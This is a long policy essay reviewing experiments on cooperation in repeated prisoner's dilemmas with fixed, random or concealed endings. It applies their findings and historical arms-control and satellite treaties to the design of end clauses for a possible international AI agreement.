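*Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time* (Bigoni, Casari and colleagues, 2015) compares fixed and random ends when players can react almost at once. The 240 participants, mostly students at the University of Bologna, each played 23 games against different partners and could switch actions about six times a second. In four of the five groups, a game lasted exactly 20 seconds, exactly 60 seconds, a random time averaging 20 seconds, or a random time averaging 60 seconds. The table shows the average percentage of time that players spent cooperating.

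| Average length | Fixed end | Random end |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 63.3 | 52.3 |
| 60 seconds | 65.5 | 66.9 |

In the long games, cooperation did not differ significantly between fixed and random ends. In the short games, a random end reduced cooperation by 11 percentage points, the opposite of what Dal Bó found. Median cooperation in the short games was 79 percent with a fixed end and 47 percent with a random one.

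Bigoni and colleagues attribute this to what players learned from earlier games. Most players either defected throughout or cooperated until the other player defected, and with experience more of them chose to cooperate. This change was slowest in the short random games, some of which ended almost immediately.

In those games, cooperators took about 1.6 seconds to respond to a partner who defected from the start. The defector earned 2 points a second until then, for a total of 3.2 points. Two cooperators earned 1 point a second each, so they did worse than this defector in any game shorter than 3.2 seconds. When random games last 20 seconds on average, about 15 percent are that short. A player who defected in one of these short games would have had reason to defect again.

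The fifth group played games of the same varying lengths as the short random sessions, but its members knew each game's length in advance. They cooperated 57.1 percent of the time, about halfway between the other two short treatments. By that measure, variation in length and uncertainty about it reduced cooperation about equally. Bigoni and colleagues consider the uncertainty more important, partly because it accounts for more of the gap after they adjust for differences between participants.

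This result may be relevant to governments even though they can't respond within seconds, because response time matters relative to the length of the game. A delay of 1.6 seconds in a 20-second game is like a delay of about five months in a five-year agreement. In this respect, an AI agreement might be closer to these games than to Dal Bó's, which lasted only two or four rounds on average.

Two other differences matter more. The players saw every defection immediately, and Bigoni and colleagues warn that cooperation might be limited or impossible if people who act this often can't observe one another perfectly. The players also learned from a series of games, some of which ended before cooperation could pay off. Governments wouldn't have a series of exclusive arrangements to learn from.

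Bigoni and colleagues suggest that their findings may explain why two ferry companies on the English Channel raised their prices substantially when it became clear that the Channel Tunnel would soon take much of their business. The approaching end of their market should have tempted each company to undercut the other, but prices stayed high.

### Learning under a known end

With experience, players also change when they stop cooperating. In the 60-second games with a fixed end, pairs stopped cooperating an average of 18 seconds before the end in their first six games, but only 7 seconds before it in their last five. In games with separate rounds, by contrast, experienced players tend to stop earlier.

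Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed five experiments and ran another at New York University, where students played 20 or 30 games with a known length of four or eight rounds. Previous studies had disagreed about whether experience makes people defect sooner. Embrey and colleagues found that many players start by switching back and forth between cooperating and defecting, and gradually learn to cooperate up to a certain round and defect after it, which raises cooperation early in the game. At the same time, players learn to defect from an earlier round, which lowers cooperation towards the end.

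Both changes appeared in the eight-round games with a low temptation. First-round cooperation rose from 80 percent in the first 15 games to 88 percent in the later ones, while last-round cooperation fell from 9 to 3 percent. The round in which cooperation most often broke down came one round earlier for every ten games played. In four-round games with a high temptation, overall cooperation fell from 15 to 9 percent.

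Embrey and colleagues estimated how each student learned, then used those estimates to simulate 1,000 games. In the eight-round games with a low temptation to defect, first-round cooperation stayed above 80 percent, although it was still declining slowly. In the other three versions, it soon fell below 10 percent. Experienced players therefore move toward what backward induction predicts, but they may move so slowly that it hardly matters.

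People cooperate more in longer games, and a common explanation is that they find it hard to reason back through many rounds. Embrey and colleagues tested another explanation. In a longer game, successful cooperation pays off for more rounds, while someone who cooperates first and then retaliates still risks being exploited only once. They calculated how confident a player must be that the other will cooperate until someone defects, if the only alternative is that the other always defects. In a game of H rounds, cooperating in this way is better than always defecting if the player's confidence exceeds

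(P − S)/[(H − 1)(R − P) + (P − S) − (T − R)].

They chose payoffs that made this figure 41 percent in both a four-round game with a low temptation to defect and an eight-round game with a high one. First-round cooperation did not differ significantly between the two, even though the longer game requires twice as many steps of backward reasoning. The value of cooperation seems to matter more than the difficulty of the reasoning.

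A ten-year agreement with a three-month detection lag has 40 periods. If the payoffs are 5 for temptation, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited, each side needs to be just over 1 percent confident that the other will reciprocate. If the temptation payoff is 41 and the payoff for being exploited is −40, the required confidence rises to 51 percent. With those payoffs and a one-year lag, even certainty isn't enough. A known end date might therefore do little harm at first if the stakes are modest and detection is quick, but could prevent cooperation altogether if the stakes are high and detection is slow.

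In most experiments, players have only an hour or two to learn. *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017) followed 94 people recruited online as they played 20 ten-round games a day for 20 weekdays. The first defection came earlier and earlier for about a week, then its timing stabilized. About 40 percent of the players cooperated throughout the experiment until their partner defected, even though others exploited them in the last rounds and earned more. Because any partner might be one of these people, it remained worthwhile for the rest to cooperate until about round eight.

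Overall cooperation stayed above 84 percent throughout the experiment. In simulations by Mao and colleagues, cooperation unravelled completely only if fewer than about 10 percent of players were resilient cooperators. With 40 percent, it remained stable for at least 4,000 games. Some of this stability may come from a fairly low temptation to defect and from players guessing that they would meet the same people again.

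Even so, only 15 to 20 percent of games had no defection, because both players had to be resilient cooperators. If two governments behaved like randomly chosen players from this group, they would probably comply for most of their agreement, but in more than four out of five cases at least one would break it before the end.

### Guessing the last round of a random game

Some people try to time their defection even when the end is random. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) had people play against a computer that cooperated until they defected and then defected for the rest of the game. The participants knew the computer's strategy and the probability that the game would continue after each round. The best plan was to cooperate in every round if that probability was above 0.5 and to defect in every round if it was below. Because the probability stayed the same throughout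 each game, it was never best to cooperate at first and defect later.

A substantial minority did so anyway. Duffy and colleagues call this "end-timing" and interpret it as a gamble on which round will be the last. End-timing became more common as participants gained experience. They may have believed that a game was more likely to end the longer it had lasted, much as some gamblers think a number is due.

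In games between people, it's hard to tell whether players defect because they guess the game is about to end or because they fear their partner is about to defect. Guesses about the end could explain part of the decline in Dal Bó's longer random games, where cooperation fell from 46 percent in the first round to 35 percent in the fourth and 25 percent in the seventh. But retaliation for earlier defections would have had the same effect.

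Governments might make a similar mistake. Even if an agreement has a constant hazard rate, officials may feel after ten years that the end is overdue and start preparing for it or breaking the rules. Publishing the odds might not prevent this, because the participants in the experiment knew the odds too.

Participants also made other mistakes. In the three groups that Duffy and colleagues studied, only 1 to 3 percent of people followed the best plan in every game. Between 40 and 54 percent cooperated at least once after their own defection had made it pointless. People who scored higher on a reasoning test made fewer such mistakes, but there is some evidence that they tried to time the end more often. A capable civil service might therefore avoid some errors and still try to time the end.

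Yet in one of the student groups, first-round cooperation was 10 percent when the continuation probability was 0.1 and 76 percent when it was 0.7. Players who know how the other side will respond may therefore adjust to the continuation probability much more than the pairs at Royal Holloway did.

A more basic objection is that no experiment can go on forever. Normann and Wallace cite the economist Reinhard Selten and two colleagues, who argue that participants know this, so backward induction still applies to games that supposedly have no last round. Governments might likewise assume that no AI agreement could last 50 years, whatever its text says, and that belief would have much the same effect as a distant backstop.

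### From students to governments

Dal Bó could change how a game ended while keeping the payoffs and expected length the same, which historians can't do with a treaty. Many students cooperated for most of a game with a known end, even after dozens of rounds of practice. A government would therefore be unwise to assume that other members of an agreement with a known end date will follow backward induction all the way to the start and defect on the first day.

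The students played for little money (Dal Bó paid them an average of $19 for about an hour), but the small sums may matter less than the ratios between the payoffs. In the experiments that Embrey and colleagues reviewed, the extra gain from defecting against a cooperator was at most four times the difference between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. With a temptation payoff of 41, the extra gain is 19 times that difference. Payoffs can greatly affect cooperation even within the range that economists have tested. In Friedman and Oprea's eight-step games, the median rate of cooperation was 75 percent with the payoffs most favourable to cooperation and zero with the least favourable.

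Governments might cooperate more than the students did because they know who their partners are, can talk to one another and will still have to deal with one another after the agreement ends. Other differences work against cooperation. The students always learned what their partner had done in the previous round, while a government would have to look for signs of a secret training run and might misread them. Each student also decided alone, whereas a government may change its policy after an election.

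None of these experiments made the last round worth more than the others. A late defection cost the partner one round's payoff, or a few seconds' payoff in the faster games. Normann and Wallace describe end-game effects as "often not troublesome", because researchers can leave the last periods out of their analysis. In an AI agreement, the last periods may matter most, because of the head start a late defector gains.

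The players also could not prepare for what would happen after the game, so the experiments provide no evidence on whether a random end would lead members to build data centres from the first day. A more relevant experiment would let players pay for an advantage that has value only after the game ends, and would make a defection in the last round worth many times as much as one in any earlier round.

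## Experiments in which players do not know the end

In most of the experiments described so far, both players had the same information about how their game would end. Economists have also studied games that resemble an agreement with a concealed end. In these games, players are given different information about the end or can choose whether to receive any.

### Cooperating past the expected end

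In *Time to Defect* (Bruttel, Güth and Kamecke, 2007), people played the game described earlier, in which one player receives the correct number of rounds and the other receives a number that is five too low. Each player knew that the partner's number was equally likely to be higher or lower than their own. Many players cooperated beyond the number of rounds they had been given.

Only the player with the lower number can do this, because the game stops at the higher one. By then, these players knew exactly when the game would end and knew that their partner didn't, so even a self-interested player had reason to keep cooperating until the last round.

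Whether governments would keep complying depends on the stakes. In the earlier example of a 25-period agreement, the member with the correct number did better by complying in period 24. But if the temptation payoff is 41 and the payoff for being exploited is −40, complying brings that member 11 on average and breaking the rules brings 44.5. The two numbers would have to be at least 39 periods apart to make compliance worthwhile. With a detection lag of three months, that is nearly ten years, so uncertainty of a year or two about the end date would not be enough.

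In *When does the game end?*, González, Güth and Levati (2005) studied public goods games, in which each member of a group decides how much to contribute to a fund that benefits everyone. Average contributions didn't change significantly when the last round was no longer common knowledge. But when players had different information about the end, contributions collapsed less often in the final rounds. Concealment may therefore affect when players defect more than how much they defect.

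### Choosing not to know

In a later experiment, Bruttel and colleagues let 384 students at the University of Jena choose whether to find out, for free, exactly how long their game would last. Games lasted between 7 and 17 rounds, 12 on average. The students knew these limits and knew that 11, 12 and 13 rounds were less likely than the other lengths. Each student played two games, with a different partner in each.

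The two roles had different payoffs. When both players cooperated, the first earned 11 points and the second 14; when both defected, they earned 6 and 8. A player who cooperated while the other defected earned only 2 points in the first role or 1 in the second. Whatever the partner did, the first player earned 4 more points by defecting than by cooperating, and the second earned 7 more.

The students played under one of four rules:

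- Students who asked learned the length, and nobody found out whether their partner had asked.
- Students who asked learned the length, and both partners saw who had asked.
- Both partners learned the length, but only if both had asked.
- Both partners learned the length if at least one had asked.

Players may have reasons to decline free information about the game's length. A player who doesn't know which round is last can't plan to defect in it, and a partner who knows this may feel safer. Bruttel and colleagues cite a bargaining experiment in which some people made offers without knowing what those offers were worth to the other side. The other side accepted almost all of them, even unfavourable ones. But declining is an ambiguous signal, because a player who intends to defect in every round doesn't need to know the length either.

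On average, 22 percent of the students declined to learn the game's length. The rate was about 28 percent when the choice was private and 16 percent when the partner would see it. If students had declined mainly to reassure their partners, more should have declined when the partner would see the choice. Perhaps some worried that a partner who knew the length would take advantage of them after seeing that they had declined.

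Governments would probably be even keener than the students to know the end date. The students could use it only to time their defection, but a government could also time its preparation. In the earlier data centre example, knowing the end date cut a member's expected spending on preparation from 80 to 16. A government would therefore pay a good deal for this information, and spying might cost less than buying it.

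Since most students wanted to know the game's length, both players declined in only 8 of the 192 pairs in the first game and 12 of the 192 in the second. In some other pairs, one player asked to know, but the other's refusal kept the length from both. Even with these pairs included, the uninformed group was small, and Bruttel and colleagues say it was too small to distinguish people who chose not to know from people who had no choice.

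### The last round

The table shows the percentage of cooperative choices in the last two rounds, averaged over both games and all four rules.

| Who knew the length | Second-last round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Both players | 38 | 14 |
| One player | 29 | 18 |
| Neither player | 33 | 30 |

Cooperation fell sharply in the last round when both players knew the length of the game, but hardly at all when neither did, a statistically significant difference. In part, this result is true almost by definition, because players can't react to a last round they don't recognise. A more informative result is that uninformed pairs still cooperated about twice as often in the last round as fully informed pairs. But uninformed pairs defected in 70 percent of their choices in that round, so concealment preserved only a low level of cooperation.

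Across all the pairs, a single game of practice made the last-round drop larger in the second game than in the first. Practice has a similar effect in experiments with known ends, which Salmi considers consistent with the theory of private end dates. In that theory, defection starts earlier when players are more likely to share the same information.

In pairs where only one player knew how long the game would last, the informed player's odds of cooperating in the last round were only about an eighth of the uninformed partner's. Averaged over the earlier rounds, the two cooperated about equally often. Theory predicts this if the stakes are modest.

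A player who defected against a cooperating partner in the last round gained 4 or 7 points, depending on the role, while the partner lost more, 13 or 9 points. These amounts are small compared with the 132 or 168 points that a player could earn from 12 rounds of mutual cooperation. In an AI agreement, the head start from a late violation might not be small compared with the gains from cooperation.

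Salmi suggests that organisations facing a major change should tell employees privately rather than publicly, because cooperation can continue while people are unsure whether their colleagues know. The experiment supports this for most of the game. But an employer may not mind much if one employee stops working hard in the last week, whereas a government could lose its security if another member of an agreement secretly trained a frontier model in the last few months.

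### Defection in the middle of the game

Uninformed pairs cooperated significantly more in the first round than pairs in which both players knew the length. From round 5 they cooperated less, and over the whole game they did no better than the others. They earned about a third of a point less per round than fully informed pairs, or roughly 35 euro cents over a game of average length. This difference could easily be due to chance.

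Bruttel and colleagues think that players who didn't know the game's length became increasingly afraid of being exploited in a round that turned out to be the last, and defected first to protect themselves. If an agreement's end date is concealed, any day might be the last, so members can never rule out a surprise violation. They may fear one throughout the agreement, whereas with a public date they would at least know when to be most careful.

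But the evidence for this is weak. The decline in the middle rounds was not significantly steeper among uninformed pairs. It also began too early to be a simple reaction to the risk of the game ending, because everyone knew there would be at least seven rounds. Players might have defected before round 7 because they expected their partners to become nervous around then. But the early lead might also have disappeared because some trusting players met partners who exploited them.

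The actual odds gave players little reason to defect early. In each of the first 13 rounds, a game that was still running had a less than 17 percent chance of ending in that round. The chance was 25 percent in round 14 and 50 percent in round 16. The continuation threshold was 0.44 for one role and 0.54 for the other. Players who applied their threshold round by round, without reasoning backward from the known limit of 17, would have had no reason to defect before round 16. But the students didn't know the exact odds and may have thought an early end was more likely than it was.

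It is also hard to separate the effect of not knowing the end date from the traits of people who choose not to know it. Bruttel and colleagues conclude that these people may be more trusting. If so, their high cooperation in the first round is weak evidence of how governments would behave under a treaty that hid the date against their wishes.

Concealment may still have an effect despite the lack of an overall difference, because the estimate is very imprecise. The odds of cooperation in uninformed pairs could plausibly have been less than half, or more than twice, those in fully informed pairs. A larger experiment that randomly assigned players to know or not know the length would settle much of this.

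Players might cooperate more if they know that their partner also declined to learn the game's length. When both players knew this, they cooperated 56 percent of the time in the first seven rounds, compared with 37 percent when they didn't know. But there were only six such pairs across both games, and the difference was not significant once the analysis allowed for the four rules. These pairs also cooperated slightly less than the others in the first round, when a reassuring signal should have had the most effect. Governments would find such a signal harder to trust than the students did. The laboratory's software guaranteed that a player who had declined didn't know the length, but a government can't easily prove that its intelligence service has kept a promise not to look for the date.

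### Guessing the end from experience

Players who are told nothing about when a game will end may work it out for themselves. Leopold-Wildburger's *The Shadow of the Past* describes an experiment in which teams played the repeated prisoner's dilemma without knowing how long a game would last or how likely it was to continue. Each team played three games, each against a different team.

The teams could estimate a game's length only from the games they had already played. Cooperation still broke down towards the end of a game, much as it does when players know the last round. It recovered when a new game began, and average cooperation rose from one game to the next. Leopold-Wildburger concludes that the teams apparently turned a game with no stated end into one with an end. Video recordings of their discussions support this.

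The third game continued after the teams seem to have expected it to stop. This time, cooperation did not recover when they learned there was more time. The extra rounds were against the same opponent, with whom cooperation had already broken down. If members of an AI agreement expected it to end after about five years and began breaking the rules in year four, they might not start complying again just because it was still in force in year six.

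The teams decided after discussion, as governments do, so in this respect they are a better comparison than students deciding alone. However, they had previous games to learn from, which the members of a first exclusive arrangement would not have. Officials would have to guess the end date from other clues, such as the usual length of treaties, the date of the next major review or the progress of the joint body's research. If they all relied on the same clues, they might come to expect the same date, even a wrong one, and members might then behave as if the treaty had announced it.

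If a joint body had several successive terms, each with a concealed end, members could use the earlier terms to guess when the next would end. Varying the terms' length widely would make this harder, but it might also reduce cooperation, as variation itself may have done in the short games at Bologna. The pairs at Royal Holloway who knew only a minimum length had no earlier games to learn from, which may be one reason their cooperation held up in periods 20 to 22.

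Experience also affects how willing people are to begin by cooperating. In *Once Nice, Always Nice?*, Fleiß and Leopold‐Wildburger (2014) matched players with a new partner after several rounds of the prisoner's dilemma to see whether they remained "nice", political scientist Robert Axelrod's term for a strategy of never defecting first. Players who had achieved mutual cooperation with their first partner were more likely to remain nice with the second, while those who had ended up in mutual defection tended to stop being nice. A concealed end that led to a surprise violation could therefore make later agreements harder to reach, even with countries not involved in the violation.

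### Who gets to look

The Jena experiment suggests that the rule for disclosing a concealed date matters a great deal. Suppose each member has a 22 percent chance of declining to look, independently of the others. If each member may look on its own, the chance that none of them learns the date is about 5 percent with two members and 0.05 percent with five. If the date is disclosed only when every member asks for it, a single refusal keeps it secret, and the chance of that is 39 percent with two members and 71 percent with five.

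A treaty could go further and give nobody the right to ask for the date, but such a rule controls only official disclosure. If one member obtains the date by spying, the others are in the position of the uninformed players in the mixed pairs, and the rule helps the spy by keeping the date from them.

Members might then be better off if the date became public. Suppose A knows the date and will comply until the last period, then exploit B. If publishing the date led both to break the rules at once, B would get 1 in every remaining period. If the date stayed secret, B would get 3 in every period except the last. If B's payoff from being exploited were 0, B would prefer secrecy when at least two periods remained. If it were −40, B would prefer publication when 21 or fewer remained, which is about five years at three months per period.

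This calculation assumes the worst outcome from publication. In the laboratory, many players still cooperated for much of the game when both knew when it would end. If governments did the same, B would lose less from publication and would prefer it even with more than five years to go.

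## What past agreements show

Players in laboratory experiments couldn't prepare for what came after the game, and they gained little by defecting in the last round. Governments that have limited their arms or shared a technology had years to prepare for the end of an agreement and far more at stake. Four agreements, each with a different kind of end clause, give some idea of how governments behaved.

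### The Washington Naval Treaty

In 1922, the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships. The *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (UK Foreign Office, 1924) allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

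The treaty was to last until at least 31 December 1936. Any of the five members could end it for all of them, on that date or later, by giving two years' notice, and all five then had to hold a conference within a year. Until a member gave notice, which fixed the end date, they knew that at least two years of limits remained but not how many more.

In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, US Secretary of State Hull (1934) confirmed that Japan's notice had arrived that day, two days before the deadline for giving notice to end the treaty in 1936. Japan's letter, reprinted in *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935), named 31 December 1936 as the last day. (Finke dates the notice to the end of a 24-year period, but the treaty was then less than 13 years old.) In an accompanying message, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito objected to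 the fixed ratios between the navies and denied that Japan intended to build up its fleet.

Around this time, Japan was designing battleships that the treaty prohibited it from building. According to Navypedia, an online warship database, the navy considered 24 designs in 1934 and 1935, ranging from 49,000 to 68,000 tons, and had settled the main features by October 1935. The resulting ship, the *Yamato*, had 18.1-inch guns. Japan laid its keel ten months after the treaty expired, according to WW2DB's *4 Nov 1937*. The treaty restricted building but not design, so Japan could prepare without violating it.

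NavWeaps, a naval history site, describes a 1936 report by the US naval attaché in Tokyo, who had obtained secret testimony by Japan's navy minister. The minister told parliament that in the "coming no-treaty period" Japan could build ships suited to its own needs, and that this advantage would make equal numbers unnecessary. His testimony is a clear example of why a government prepares for a known end date.

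Britain prepared as well. Hansard (1936) records the navy minister, Sir Samuel Hoare, telling Parliament in July that the government was ordering two battleships so that builders could lay the keels in January 1937, "the earliest moment permitted by the Washington Naval Treaty". The specifications wouldn't be complete until October, and the government and the builders would settle the price later. Few shipyards could do the work, because Britain had built few battleships in the previous ten years. Both keels were laid on 1 January, according to Papers Past's *New Battleships*. British Paramount News' *Two for Navy* (1937), subtitled "Treaty Ends, Race Begins", showed the event to cinema audiences.

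The US Congress had tried to avoid starting such a race. Roosevelt (1937) explained in *Statement by President Roosevelt, January 8, 1937* that Congress had funded two battleships on condition that another signatory of the 1930 London naval treaty began building replacements first. He ordered construction, citing contracts that Britain had signed in July 1936, during the countdown, and a keel that France had laid on 12 December.

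But Britain and the United States would probably have built these ships anyway. The 1922 schedule let each of them start ten replacement battleships between 1931 and 1936. The London treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, postponed all of them until 1937. Even without Japan's notice, both countries would have had ageing fleets that year and been legally free to replace them. Three American battleships would be more than 26 years old before the new ones were ready.

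Britain also kept its new ships to 35,000 tons. Japan walked out of talks on a successor treaty in January 1936, but Britain, France and the United States signed one in March that preserved this limit. They raised it to 45,000 tons in June 1938, after Japan refused to disclose what it was building. Three of the five members therefore kept the limit after the original treaty ended, until a former member's secrecy led them to raise it.

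In January 1938, about two months after work on the *Yamato* began, a US attaché reported that Japan was building two battleships of considerably more than 35,000 tons. American intelligence took much longer to learn what the ships could do. Japan had given the guns a misleading name, and in October 1942 US naval intelligence still underestimated their calibre, putting it at 16 inches. Inspectors under an AI agreement might have the same difficulty if they found a secret data centre but couldn't examine the models trained there.

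Japan's reasons for leaving had little to do with the date. Asada (1993), in *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty*, uses Japanese naval records to trace strong opposition among officers back to the 1920s. Fatton (2017), in *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*, argues that leaving made strategic sense for the navy, and that civilian leaders were too weak to overrule it. *Return to great power competition* describes how the navy lost control of public debate after the 1930 London conference and the 1931 Manchurian crisis, then campaigned to regain it.

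A random end date would probably not have prevented Japan's preparations either. Drawings cost little compared with ships, so a navy that expected the limits to end someday could have kept a design ready for as long as necessary. Keeping British shipyards ready to build battleships through a long ban, however, would have been expensive, and Hoare's explanation suggests that Britain had let much of that capacity go.

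### New START

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. According to Finke, the treaty was to last ten years, could be extended by up to five, and allowed either country to withdraw on three months' notice after extraordinary events. The two countries extended it for the full five years shortly before it was due to expire in February 2021. From then on, both knew that it couldn't run past 5 February 2026 without a new agreement. Of the four cases, this is the closest to a fixed end in game theory.

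Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, three years before the treaty was due to expire. It accused the United States of failing to comply, but the war in Ukraine explains the timing better than the approaching expiry does. President Putin announced the suspension a year after the invasion and linked it to Western support for Ukrainian attacks on Russian bomber bases. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2022 Russia had refused to resume them. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and stopped sharing some of its own data in response.

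Russia promised to keep within the numerical limits until the treaty expired, and seems largely to have done so. The US State Department reported in January 2025 that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number at times during 2024. The department couldn't be sure, partly because inspections had stopped. Even if Russia did exceed the limit, the violation was much smaller than backward induction predicts.

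In September 2025, Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the two countries made no formal agreement before the treaty expired. Trump then called for a new and better treaty instead of an extension. A few days later, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said Russia would stay within the old limits for as long as the United States did. The treaty's expiry therefore didn't set off a visible arms race, at least at first.

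One reason may be that neither country had much to gain from a late violation. Each had well over a thousand warheads ready to use, and a few hundred more wouldn't have allowed it to disarm the other. In terms of the earlier models, the temptation payoff was low even in the last period, but it could be very high in an AI agreement.

Both countries had also been prepared from the start for New START to end. The treaty limited deployed warheads, but each side kept others in storage that it could put back on missiles and bombers. In 2023, a bipartisan commission created by the US Congress recommended that the United States prepare to do this. Its main concern was that the country would soon face two nuclear rivals of similar strength, Russia and China, so the recommendation isn't good evidence of an end-date effect. Under an AI agreement, idle chips left under national control would be a similar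 reserve.

### The Iran nuclear deal

In 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The other parties were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. The deal's main provisions lapsed at different times, with some periods counted from its formal adoption in October 2015 and others from the start of implementation in January 2016.

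| Provision | Planned duration |
|---|---|
| UN restrictions on arms transfers | 5 years |
| UN restrictions on ballistic missiles | 8 years |
| Remaining EU nuclear-related sanctions | 8 years |
| Limit on the number of working centrifuges | 10 years |
| Special procedure for restoring UN sanctions | 10 years |
| Limits on uranium enrichment and stockpiles | 15 years |

The first three could end sooner if the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-affiliated nuclear inspectorate, concluded that all nuclear material in Iran was in peaceful use. Some AI proposals similarly end restrictions when a condition is met, or on a backstop date if it isn't, but the IAEA's finding would have lifted restrictions on Iran without ending the limits on enrichment. Iran would have gained something by opening its programme to inspectors, and the other parties would have kept the limits, their most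 important protection. The IAEA never reached that conclusion, so each provision kept its scheduled end date.

The end dates were controversial from the start. President Obama acknowledged in April 2015 that after about 13 years, Iran might need almost no time to produce enough material for a bomb. Critics argued that Iran could comply until the limits expired and then legally build a large enrichment industry. Supporters replied that ten or fifteen years was a long time and that some inspections would continue indefinitely.

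In January 2018, President Trump demanded that the limits in the Iran nuclear deal never expire. He withdrew the United States in May, calling the expiry provisions unacceptable. He also objected that the deal didn't cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad, and he had promised during the 2016 campaign to abandon it. The expiry dates were only part of the reason for the withdrawal, but they gave the deal's opponents a strong argument more than seven years before the first of the main nuclear limits was due to lapse.

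The United States left early partly because it feared what the other side would be free to do later. It didn't try to gain an advantage in the last period, so this wasn't end-game defection. The models in which members comply until someone breaks the rules don't include this kind of early exit. An AI agreement with a known end could fail in the same way if one member thought another would benefit more from its expiry.

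Iran's violations look more like retaliation than a response to the deal's end dates. Before the American withdrawal, the IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Iran waited about a year after the withdrawal before exceeding the limits on stockpiles and enrichment in July 2019, then went further in stages. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, far above the permitted 3.67 percent and close to weapons grade. In October 2023, European governments cited these violations when they kept sanctions that they had been due to lift that month.

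A deadline did affect what happened in 2025. Britain, France or Germany could restore the old UN sanctions on Iran through a 30-day procedure called snapback, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. This option was due to expire on 18 October. On 12 June, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations to inspectors. Israel attacked Iran the next day, the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA.

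The three European governments offered to postpone the October deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, let inspectors return and accounted for its enriched uranium. When Iran didn't meet these conditions, they started the snapback procedure on 28 August, and the sanctions returned a month later. The deadline clearly influenced the timing of snapback, though it would be a stretch to attribute the military attacks to it.

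In this case the enforcers, rather than a violator, had to hurry because they were about to lose their power to punish. The negotiators could have reduced this pressure by having the penalties expire later than the limits.

The parties also disagreed about whether the Security Council resolution behind the deal had expired. Iran, Russia and China rejected the return of sanctions and declared on 18 October that it had. The Europeans held that snapback had restored the earlier resolutions. The date in the text didn't settle the question because its effect depended on whether snapback was valid.

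### Intelsat

Intelsat, the satellite consortium founded in 1964, comes closest to an exclusive arrangement. Its interim terms committed members to a single global system and, as Forethought notes, did not allow regional ones. These terms applied until definitive ones took effect, which the negotiators hoped would happen by January 1970 but did not happen until February 1973. Members knew roughly when they would renegotiate, but they had no date on which they would be free to compete if the talks failed.

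All sides expected the American lead in satellite technology to shrink, which would strengthen Europe's bargaining position. The United States therefore tried to make the interim period as long as possible. Before they joined, European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology and decided to negotiate instead.

Some members developed their own capacity during the interim period. France and West Germany agreed in 1967 to build two experimental communications satellites called Symphonie. Canada launched a satellite for domestic use in November 1972, three months before the definitive terms took effect. Neither project amounted to a rival global system, and the first Symphonie satellite did not reach orbit until December 1974. The European rocket meant to carry it had failed, and the United States had agreed to launch it only if its owners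 did not use it commercially.

It is hard to say whether the promised renegotiation encouraged these projects, because France and West Germany also wanted a space industry and Canada needed to reach remote communities. Forethought's history describes competition from domestic systems in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s, but it doesn't show that members invested to strengthen their position in the talks. The definitive terms included a procedure for setting up separate systems, although the United States had wanted to exclude such systems.

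Building a rival system before the talks was unattractive for several reasons. Members already received satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data. The United States controlled the rockets. A successful competitor would have earned money and prestige, but it wouldn't have threatened anyone's survival. The Soviet Union, which had never joined, set up its own system in 1971, but it remained small. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade.

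In an AI consortium, a promised renegotiation could give members a different reason to prepare. A country with its own data centres and researchers could credibly threaten to leave, which might get it more votes or a larger share of the benefits. It would have reason to build this capacity even if it hoped the consortium would continue.

### End clauses in other treaties

Finke's proposal for how an AI agreement should end draws on a survey of nine weapons and environmental treaties. They include the Washington Naval Treaty and START, a 1991 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union that was due to last 15 years, with five-year extensions.

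| Treaty | Stated duration | Withdrawals |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years at first | North Korea, 2003 (disputed) |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | United States, 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | None |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | None | None |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | None | None |
| Paris Agreement on climate change (2015) | None | United States, twice |
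| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Unlimited | None |

Finke finds that none of these treaties includes criteria for ending the whole treaty. Most of their end clauses concern a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. This may be because many of the treaties would still be needed even if they succeeded. For example, the world will presumably still want a ban on biological weapons however well the present one works. Supporters of temporary limits on AI, by contrast, hope that safety research will eventually make those limits unnecessary.

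The Iran deal wasn't part of the survey, and the IAEA finding could have ended only some of its restrictions. The 1919 Treaty of Versailles also let one part end early if a condition was met. Allied troops would occupy the Rhineland, in western Germany, for up to 15 years, but would leave at once if Germany fulfilled all its obligations sooner. Conditional ends therefore have some precedent, but an AI agreement that ended entirely when experts declared the technology safe would be new.

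The table also shows that a treaty with no end date can still end. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted defences against nuclear missiles for 30 years before the United States withdrew. President George W. Bush argued that the treaty prevented the country from defending itself against terrorists and hostile states, and that the world had changed since the Soviet Union collapsed.

### Random and concealed ends

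None of these agreements, and no well-known treaty, had an end date that was chosen at random or hidden from its members. Secret treaties hid their terms only from outsiders.

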